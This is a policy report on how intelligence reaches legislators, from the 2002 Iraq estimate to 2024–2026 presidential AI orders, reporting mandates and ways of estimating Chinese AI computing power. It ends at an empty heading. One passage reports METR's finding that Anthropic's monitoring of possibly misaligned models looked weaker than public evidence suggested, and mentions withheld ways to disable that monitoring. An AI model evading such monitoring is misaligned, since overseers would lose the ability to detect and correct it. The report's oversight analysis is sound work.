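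Officials had a security reason for leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that rockets were a plausible cover story. That concern is reasonable in general, but it was weak here because the white paper already disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. The omission therefore kept American readers from learning that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts, without hiding the doubt itself from Iraq.

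The white paper also had no section on when Iraq might use its weapons. Officials had low confidence in those judgments, and one official thought publishing them would amount to "telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". Yet they were probably the part most relevant to the vote. The classified text linked possible Iraqi attacks on American soil to the regime's fear that it was about to be destroyed, which an invasion would create. On October 7, three days after the white paper was released, the CIA declassified some of this material in a letter to Graham, who had pressed for it.

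### Few readers, and no way to use what they read

The House voted on October 10 and the Senate in the early hours of October 11. In 2004 The Washington Post reported, citing congressional aides responsible for guarding the estimate, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary. There is no official count, and the aides could have missed someone, but no one has seriously suggested that most members read the full estimate.

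Members had to read the estimate in a secure room and could not take a copy away. Most of their personal staff had no clearance for it, so a senator who wanted to know whether the tubes suited a centrifuge could not hand the question to an adviser, as he or she would with a farm bill. An analyst at the State Department's bureau told Senate staff that many readers of estimates never get beyond the key judgments. The key judgments mentioned the Energy Department's disagreement and pointed to the State Department's, but readers needed the technical arguments in the body of the text to judge which side was right.

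Members who did read the estimate could not say much about it. In 2007 Durbin, who had voted against the war, told the Senate that he knew in 2002 that the public was hearing something different from the classified intelligence, but that the committee's secrecy rules had kept him from saying so. He could tell his colleagues to read the estimate, but he could not tell them what it said. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, though their own chamber can still punish them.

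Executive branch officials had more freedom because they could declassify the passages they wanted to use. The Senate committee's final report found that several of the administration's claims about Iraqi weapons went beyond the intelligence available at the time, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. While the estimate was secret, voters could not check those claims against it. The White House released most of the key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion. When the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for open records, requested the whole estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages. Only 14 contained text, and nearly all of that text was already public (National Security Archive (2004)). The group's director, Thomas Blanton, later said that the state "leaks from the top" (National Security Archive (2006)).

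Section 307 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would require the agencies to notify the intelligence committees and the national archivist when they use certain powers to declassify information, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committees would then know what officials had chosen to release, but would still have to work out what those officials had held back.

### The 2004 review and Directive 203

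The Senate committee published its review in July 2004, after its staff interviewed more than 200 people. It concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. So a member who read every page of the estimate would have learned about the dissents, but would also have read many overconfident claims. Some of the white paper's errors came from the classified text.

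The committee blamed "group think". Iraq had hidden weapons programs before 1991, and analysts assumed that it was doing so again. They treated ambiguous purchases as evidence of weapons and the lack of clear evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no human sources of its own inside Iraq reporting on weapons. The claim about an expanded biological weapons program relied mainly on one informant, whom American intelligence officers could not question directly.

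Another finding was about "layering", the practice of building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Analysts had treated a certain kind of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From that they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and from that they inferred renewed production and a stockpile of up to 500 tons. If each of these three steps had a 70 percent chance of being right, given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be only about 34 percent. An assessment of a foreign AI laboratory could easily go wrong in the same way if analysts inferred a training run from electricity use, a model from the training run, and a dangerous capability from the model.

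The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraqi weapons. Durbin supported the report but objected that the committee had not interviewed senior policymakers. He also complained that the CIA had refused to hand over a one-page summary of the estimate written for the President, although 80 copies had gone to the White House. Committee staff could only take notes from it. Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA who had reviewed the prewar intelligence for Tenet, told the committee that it shared the blame, because other senators relied on it to look into such things for them.

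Later in 2004, Congress passed the law that created the DNI and called for standards for intelligence analysis. The DNI issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and point out where a judgment has changed. The directive also assigns ranges to words of probability, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely". Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. Section 603 of the Senate's 2027 bill would write the directive into law.

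Under these rules, reviewers should reject a flat statement that Iraq "has" chemical weapons. But the directive, which covers how analysts write, does not give any legislator or citizen a right to read the result.

### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason to keep an estimate secret is to protect the people and methods behind it. If a public report revealed that a foreign laboratory's unreleased model had passed a particular test, the laboratory would know that someone had seen the results. It might find the informant or move the work to a network the NSA cannot reach. The agencies would then be unable to warn about the next model.

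Secrecy also keeps rivals from learning what the United States doesn't know. If an agency admitted that its analysts cannot tell whether a certain data center is training models, a rival would learn where to train them without being detected. Caveats are therefore sometimes more sensitive than conclusions, which makes it harder to require agencies to publish them.

An analyst who expects to see a dissent in the newspapers may also soften it, particularly if it contradicts the President. This concern is probably partly right, but the Iraq estimate is poor evidence for it, because the analysts wrote in secret and most of them still agreed with one another and were wrong.

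None of this required the white paper to state judgments as facts. The words "we judge" do not reveal any source. A public version can leave out the evidence and still state how certain the agencies are. If a caveat is too sensitive to print, the agencies can leave out the claim it qualifies.

### A parallel at an AI company

In August 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a report on the risks from its own AI and gave a fuller version to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think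 its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR examined another part of the report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This case is closer to the wording problem of 2002. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two. While the doubts left out in 2002 made a foreign threat look more certain, this omission made a company's own technology look a little further below a threshold.

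Unlike the CIA, which was assessing Iraq, Anthropic was assessing itself, and it had partly different reasons for secrecy. It withheld some information that resembled an intelligence secret, such as ways to disable its monitoring, which it wanted to keep out of search engines and training data. But its November redactions were commercial. They covered most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Anthropic said its aim was to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

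METR could also speak more freely than a senator. It published its disagreement, disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers of the 2002 white paper had no comparable list. But METR is not a government body and has only the access that Anthropic allows. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company's staff to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

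Legislators are in a weaker position here than the American senators of 2002, who could go to a room and read the estimate. In late November 2026, the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November report. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

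## Presidential orders on AI since 2024

Presidents have given US intelligence agencies much of their direction on AI, often faster than Congress could have. The orders Joe Biden and Donald Trump have issued since October 2024 differ widely in what they direct the agencies to monitor, but none requires a report to Congress on the results.

### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called NSM-25. Such a memorandum directs federal agencies and does not bind companies. Its main tasks for the DNI's office, the NSA and the Energy Department were these:

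| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI, with White House staff | Review the intelligence priorities, so that agencies get better at spotting foreign intelligence threats to US AI developers and chipmakers | 90 days (January 22, 2025) |
| ODNI | Identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the likeliest ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them | 180 days (April 22, 2025), then ongoing |
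| ODNI | Report to the President on the intelligence community's work under the memorandum | 270 days (July 21, 2025), then yearly for at least five years |
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks | 120 days (February 21, 2025) |
| Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
| Energy | Complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 180 days |
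| Energy, with two other agencies | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological risks | 210 days (May 22, 2025) |
| Energy | Start a pilot project for those tests, and send the President a first yearly assessment of the nuclear results | 270 days |

Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office on January 20, 2025, with the earliest two days later. Other tasks concerned the government's own use of AI. For example, the NSA director had to issue minimum security rules within 150 days.

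The first two tasks for ODNI concerned foreign spies and saboteurs who might target American AI. The public text contained no instruction for the agencies to assess how capable foreign models were. Such an instruction may have been in the classified annex, which covered "countering adversary use of AI" and, according to officials cited by SpaceDaily, dealt mainly with threats from adversaries.

The testing tasks mostly covered American models, which the testers could run themselves if the developer agreed. Biden made the AI Safety Institute the developers' main contact. The institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed CAISI, had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release.

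The NSA and the Energy Department would add tests that require classified information. To check whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know the right answer, which is classified. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the secrecy rules.

The institute and the Energy Department would then summarize their findings for the President every year. Biden did not ask them to send anything to Congress. The intelligence committees should still have received the memorandum and its annex, like other presidential directives, but they had no fixed date for receiving the findings.

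### The 2023 rule on large training runs

Officials can arrange voluntary tests only for models they know about. Biden had tried to ensure they would know through Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models whose training used, or would use, more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defense.

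Companies had to report planned and current training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. In September 2024 Commerce proposed that companies report every quarter whether they expected to cross the threshold within the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions.

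This would have removed one of the problems with a trigger based on training compute, since developers know their own chips' utilization rate and outsiders would not have had to guess it. Because the rule covered planned training, officials could also have heard about a model months before anyone could test it, but only if its developer was within reach of US law. The reports went to Commerce, which is outside the intelligence community, and the order did not require Commerce to pass them to Congress.

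Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Commerce had not yet finalized its proposal.

### The memorandum's replacement

NSM-25 is no longer in force either. It lasted 16 months longer than the revoked order, although Biden had issued it to carry out part of that order and had taken many of its definitions from there. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Trump had also told officials in January 2025 to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. Officials working on the supply-chain list that spring may reasonably have been unsure whether it was still wanted, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the tasks the agencies finished.

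On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, and most of the new text is about getting AI to soldiers and analysts sooner. But it is clearer about foreign AI than the public text it replaced. The DNI must "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten US security or competitiveness. This covers chips, data centers, models, their uses and other countries' AI policies.

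The instruction has no deadline or reporting cycle. Trump told the Secretary of State to plan how to share the DNI's findings with allies, but he did not mention Congress, which must rely on the DNI's general duty to keep it informed. A new classified annex was due by September 3, 2026, and may contain more precise instructions.

NSPM-11 also gave the agencies until October 3 to form partnerships with willing American companies to protect the companies' models from theft. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center, which also appears in the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027. Partners might share threat intelligence, vet staff, secure data centers or attack a model together to find its weaknesses. The agencies would probably learn a lot about what the companies have built, though that is not the stated purpose.

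The Energy Department's nuclear tests and yearly report to the President do not reappear in NSPM-11 or in the executive order Trump signed three days earlier.

### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about models that are good at hacking. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, the process that led to the order began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that posed serious cybersecurity risks.

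Trump gave agencies 30 days to step up the defense of federal computer systems. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry could find and fix software flaws together. By August 1, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, had to design a review process for new models. Under the order, it should work roughly as follows:

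1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government tests the model's cyber abilities on a classified benchmark and compares the result with a set threshold.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids or banks, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defenses.

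The developer can decline at any point, and the order states that it does not authorize a mandatory license. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The NSA has the largest part of any intelligence agency in this process. The order does not mention the DNI, who in October became chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force. The order gives the NSA director a "determination" to make, which could mean setting the threshold or deciding when to share test results with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, though the first reading seems more natural. In a June letter, the Office of Sen. Ted Budd (2026) adopts the second.

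Keeping the tests classified prevents developers from training a model on the questions, but it also makes it hard for a developer who disagrees with a result to check it. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

### How voluntary is the review?

Officials were testing models before the president issued the order. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the new framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

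In June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours and restored access gradually after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Around the same time, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

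The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, took these events as proof that the voluntary program was really a licensing system (*What Should Be Done* (2026)). The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with it, reached a similar conclusion. Just Security, a legal website, emphasizes the order's limits. Trump cited no statute that would allow a compulsory scheme, and courts would probably block one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether export-control rules fit what Commerce did to Anthropic.

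The legal point is probably right, but it may not matter much to a company with a launch date to meet, because a court case takes months. A developer that has watched a competitor switch off its best model also has good reason to cooperate with the reviewers. The amount of pressure would be easier to judge if the public knew who had refused and what happened next.

The White House has not published the framework. It finished the text by the deadline and planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump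 to release the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models it covers.

One reason to keep the test questions and the exact threshold secret is that a foreign developer could learn from them what the NSA worries about. It is less clear why the steps of the review or the list of participating agencies should be secret.

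### What Congress learns about the review

Members of Congress have had to ask for this information by letter. In August, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues wrote to senior officials (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked which officials evaluate models and decide on their release, what part the NSA plays, and which laws the administration relies on (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the senators wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

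Two months after Trump signed the order, a member of the committee that oversees the NSA was asking what the NSA's role was. She may have known more from closed briefings and wanted an answer she could quote, but the order gave her no right to a briefing or a public answer.

Section 502 of the National Security Act might not require the NSA to tell Congress when it tests an American company's model with the company's consent. The section covers intelligence activities, and such testing looks more like the NSA's other job, protecting computer systems. Executive branch lawyers relied on a similar distinction in 2019, when they concluded that the law did not require the DNI to send the Ukraine whistleblower complaint to Congress. The DNI's duty to report presidential directives probably does not cover the framework either, because agencies wrote it rather than the President.

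### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress has ordered one study of foreign AI that comes with a deadline. Section 1535 of the 2026 defense authorization act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months.

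Much of the committee's work concerns how the Pentagon should use and control AI more advanced than any that exists today, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The committee must also assess how adversaries' AI may develop, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence, and develop ways to defend against it.

By January 31, 2027, the Deputy Secretary must report the findings to the congressional defense committees, which handle military policy and spending. The report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. It resembles the recurring report on Iran in that respect, but Congress asked for it only once. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

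The intelligence committees are not among the recipients, although a few of their members also sit on the defense committees. The Pentagon's intelligence chief has a seat on the steering committee, but the DNI and the CIA do not. The Secretary could add the NSA because it is part of the department. The assessment of adversaries may therefore rely heavily on military intelligence unless the steering committee asks the other agencies for help.

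Little is publicly known about what the committee has done. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The January report should be the first substantial public evidence of the committee's work.

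### Should Congress rely on presidential orders?

A President can cancel presidential orders at any time without asking Congress, which makes them risky to rely on. Trump cancelled orders twice within 17 months. Biden had wanted ODNI to report every year for at least five years, but Trump ended the requirement before the second report was due.

Trump made both decisions public, but other changes are harder to notice. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. A President could also rewrite a classified annex without the public knowing, though the intelligence committees should hear about it.

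Defenders of presidential orders can reply that Congress moves too slowly for AI. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Trump signed his order in early June, and the review framework was ready by August 1. Section 1535 became law in December 2025, and the report it requires is due more than 13 months later. If Congress had written the 10^26 threshold into law in 2023, it would have had to pass another law to lower it once smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models.

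The speed at which AI changes is a good reason to let the President decide what the agencies watch and how they test models. It is a much weaker reason to leave Congress out, since a duty to report does not become outdated when the technology changes. Congress could require the DNI to send the intelligence committees, every six months, whatever the agencies have found under the President's current instructions on AI. It could also require notice within a few days whenever the President changes or cancels one of those instructions. Neither requirement would delay the President in making such changes.

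Agencies sometimes ignore laws too, as they did with the working group on the war in Ukraine, but in that case the committees could at least order them to try again. When Trump canceled the yearly reports under NSM-25, Congress had not set a deadline of its own that it could enforce.

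## Assessing China's AI: what can be observed and what Congress has asked for

Most of the foreign AI that Trump told the DNI to prioritize in June 2026 is Chinese. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American analysts can download and test them. It is harder to find out what the companies have built but not released, how much computing power they have, and what they will be able to do in a year.

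### How analysts would estimate a foreign AI program

Analysts would probably start with chips, because a laboratory usually needs tens of thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and few factories can make good ones. China has three main sources: legal imports, smuggled chips, and chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Export records cover the legal imports fairly well. To find smuggled chips, analysts can look for shell companies and for shipments to third countries that never reach the stated buyer. To estimate the domestic supply, they need to know the yield, which is the share of chips that work. A factory that processes 1,000 silicon wafers a month, with 60 chips on each, makes 18,000 usable chips a month at a yield of 30 percent and 30,000 at 50 percent.

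A count of the chips inside China would miss some of the computing power Chinese companies use, because they can also rent chips in other countries. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that weak domestic chips make Chinese developers depend on foreign cloud computing. A Senate bill, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), would require officials to estimate this remote use, as well as the number of smuggled chips and their share of China's total computing power. Export-license assessments proposed in the 2027 authorization bills would need much of the same data.

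Analysts would next look for data centers. Satellite images can show a center's size, its cooling equipment, and the power lines and substations that serve it. The power supply limits how many chips can run at once, and infrared images may show whether the site is giving off heat. But the images can't show which chips are inside, who is using them, or whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites.

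Analysts learn more about methods from job advertisements, research papers and patents. An advertisement might list experience with a particular chip as a requirement, and a paper might describe a cheaper way to train. This evidence often appears months after the work, and companies can leave out their best ideas. If a productive team stops publishing, it may have started secret work, or its members may have left.

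Government purchasing records can show who uses the models. In a November 2026 report, two House committees cited records in which the Chinese military sought servers that could run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees also said that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading developer, several times, but did not disclose what the visitors discussed. The visits make a connection between Zhipu and the unit plausible, but they don't show that Zhipu built anything for it.

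The best evidence of what Chinese AI can do comes from testing released models. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. With the weights, American testers can run a model on their own machines, remove its safeguards, and see what it can do after further training. Their results can still mislead if the model behaves differently in situations they did not test.

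American analysts could also lose their easiest way to measure Chinese progress if the Chinese government stopped companies from releasing models with open weights. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

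To learn about unreleased models, the agencies need secret collection. A source inside a laboratory could pass on test results or the date a training run began, and the NSA might intercept messages about either. A stolen copy of the weights would be more useful, because Americans could test the model themselves. However, a single employee may know only part of a project, and managers in China, like those elsewhere, exaggerate to their superiors. The laboratory's own tests may also be poor.

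### A 100-megawatt data center

Suppose satellite images show a Chinese data center with a 100-megawatt power supply, and analysts want to know how large a model its owner could train there in three months. They might reason as follows:

1. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The site can therefore hold about 71,000 chips.
2. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, so together they can perform about 7.1 × 10^19.
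3. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of capacity, the site performs about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second.
4. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives a total of about 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

The images support only the first number, 100 megawatts. The table below changes one of the other assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Low case | Total operations | High case | Total operations |
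|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 2 kilowatts | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 kilowatt | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Speed of each chip | 5 × 10^14 per second | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^15 per second | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Share of capacity in use | 20 percent | 1.1 × 10^26 | 50 percent | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Length of the run | 45 days | 1.1 × 10^26 | 120 days | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Share of chips on this run | 50 percent | 1.1 × 10^26 | 100 percent | 2.2 × 10^26 |

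The total is about 10^25 operations if all five assumptions take their low values and about 10^27 if all five take their high values, a hundredfold range. But the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, analysts can combine them on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of the sum of the squared ranges, which gives a ninefold range, from about 3.4 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^26. The midpoint on that scale is about 10^26, less than half the first estimate, because that estimate assumed fairly high values for the last three rows.

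The 10^26 threshold in Biden's 2023 order falls in the middle of this range, so the DNI could not determine from the images alone whether the site had crossed it. A purchase record that gave the number and type of chips would narrow the range to a factor of about four and a half. If a source also told the DNI when the run began and ended, the factor would fall to about three.

### Why computing power does not settle ability

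Even an exact count of operations would not show what the finished model could do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimate the computing power behind Claude, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

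The hypothetical site could therefore perform more than twice as many operations in 90 days as most of those Claude models needed. Whether its owner could build an equally good model depends on the owner's algorithms, data and staff, which analysts can't judge from a satellite image. If the owner's methods were as good as Anthropic's, a site this size would be enough for a model near the frontier, but if they needed three times as much computing power for the same result, 2.2 × 10^26 operations would be worth only about 7 × 10^25 of Anthropic's.

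LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They worried that this undermines proposals for international agreements on AI, because many of them rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Inspectors could miss a dangerous project if a smaller cluster is enough to run it.

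Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If he is right, a very large training run is still a useful warning that someone is trying to build one of the best models. It is less useful for detecting models a few months behind, which may already be good enough to break into networks.

AI companies have begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A spy who obtained a laboratory's loss figures would know more than an analyst with a satellite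 image, but would still not know what reinforcement learning had added.

### Did the agencies foresee DeepSeek's advance?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The release caused a panic in US markets, according to CyberScoop. Most American companies had yet to publicly match OpenAI's recent work on such models, according to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute. The institute describes R1 as the first time a Chinese developer had seemingly moved ahead of most American companies.

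No public evidence settles whether the intelligence agencies expected this. The surprise of investors and commentators shows little about what the CIA knew. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that the government "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI", according to HSToday. The committee may have thought R1 had surprised officials, but it could equally have been thinking of future models.

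Some warning signs were public. DeepSeek had previewed a reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3, the model underlying R1, in December. An analyst who tested both would probably have expected something like R1, though not necessarily the market's reaction. The committee also concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and that it reportedly had tens of thousands of chips now restricted from export to China. If so, agencies watching smugglers and suspicious accounts might have had earlier clues, though the committee was judging with hindsight.

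ODNI published its annual threat assessment in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. ODNI judged that China had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That judgment describes China's ambition, so it isn't evidence that the agencies had noticed DeepSeek.

In the 2026 intelligence authorization act, Congress responded to DeepSeek by telling the DNI to write standards for removing its app from the agencies' national security systems. Congress allowed exceptions for national security and research, so analysts can still study the app. It did not ask in the public text for a review of what the agencies had predicted, though it may have done so in the classified annex.

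### What Congress has asked for

Congress has asked for a good deal of intelligence on Chinese technology, but the 2026 act does not require an estimate devoted to China's AI. It does require a biotechnology estimate, due in December 2026, which must also cover any other "significant technology or science sector the Director considers related". The DNI could use that clause to cover AI that helps design drugs or viruses, but using it to cover AI for hacking would be hard to justify.

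Two other provisions could help with collection. The DNI had until June 2026 to name a mission manager responsible for all intelligence collection on China, a position lasting until the end of 2030. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 7511* summarizes an earlier law that expanded a yearly assessment of China's economic and technological capabilities, including AI, and has working groups study China's investments in AI and American weaknesses in the supply chain.

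The main reports, existing and proposed, are these:

| Report | Deadline | Recipients | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy for intelligence on emerging technologies | February 2026; copy to Congress 30 days after completion | Intelligence, homeland security and appropriations committees | Not specified | In force |
| List of Chinese entities that support the military | June 2026, then yearly for two years | Intelligence, defense and foreign affairs committees | Not specified | In force |
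| Worldwide threat assessment | First Monday in February each year | Intelligence and armed services committees | Unclassified, with optional classified annex | In force; 2025 edition appeared in March, 2026 edition due February 2 |
| Estimate on China's AI (H.R. 6909) | 180 days after passage | "Congress" | Not specified | Introduced December 18, 2025 |
| Report on China's AI power (S. 5382) | 180 days after passage, then yearly for three years | Seven committees, including both intelligence committees | Unclassified, with optional classified annex | Introduced August 7, 2026 |

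Outsiders cannot tell whether the DNI delivered the first two reports on time. The list of military supporters covers businesses and universities as well as weapons makers, so it could include AI laboratories, but Congress did not ask how capable those laboratories' models are.

H.R. 6909, the *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), comes closest to requiring a dedicated estimate. Representatives Eugene Vindman (D-VA) and August Pfluger (R-TX) introduced it, and the House referred it to the Intelligence Committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025*, lists no later action.

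The estimate would have five parts. The DNI would assess whether Chinese commercial AI discriminates by ethnicity, religion, politics or nationality, and would analyze the systems' training data, designs and intended uses. The DNI would also assess their possible use in propaganda and surveillance, the risks of their spread around the world, and ways to monitor and counter harmful uses. These subjects are reasonable, but none directly covers how capable the best Chinese models are or how soon they might match American ones. The bill's definition of AI includes nearly any software that does a task requiring "human-like cognition", so much of the estimate could be about cameras and chatbots. The bill also calls for recommendations, which intelligence agencies traditionally leave to policymakers in their estimates.

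The *China AI Power Report Act*, which Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner introduced in the Senate, is much closer to what an analyst of frontier AI would want. For each important Chinese model, the Secretaries of Commerce and State would report its training compute and test results, where its developer trained it, and how the developer got the chips. They would also assess its ability to hack, to help with biology and to speed up AI research, and compare it with the best American models. They would have to give priority to technologies that could support advanced systems, including systems "not yet deployed or publicly disclosed". They would consult the DNI and other officials, and reuse existing intelligence where they could.

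The bill's weakness is its length. Its 16 subjects include the transistor count of chips and the price of humanoid robots, so officials could easily fill the report with hardware figures and say little about the models. The bill also guarantees public figures only on how many AI chips China made in the past year, how many it will probably make in the next, and how far its technology has spread abroad. The Secretaries could put the assessment of hacking ability in the classified annex. They would have to brief the committees within 90 days of each report.

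Congress has not settled who should receive this report. A House version of the *China AI Power Report Act* makes the Secretary of Commerce alone responsible for producing it. In June 2026 James Moylan, the delegate from Guam, offered a similar provision in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that would have sent the report only to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, and not to either intelligence committee.

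None of the provisions in the table requires urgent notification of a major Chinese advance.

### The November 2026 House report

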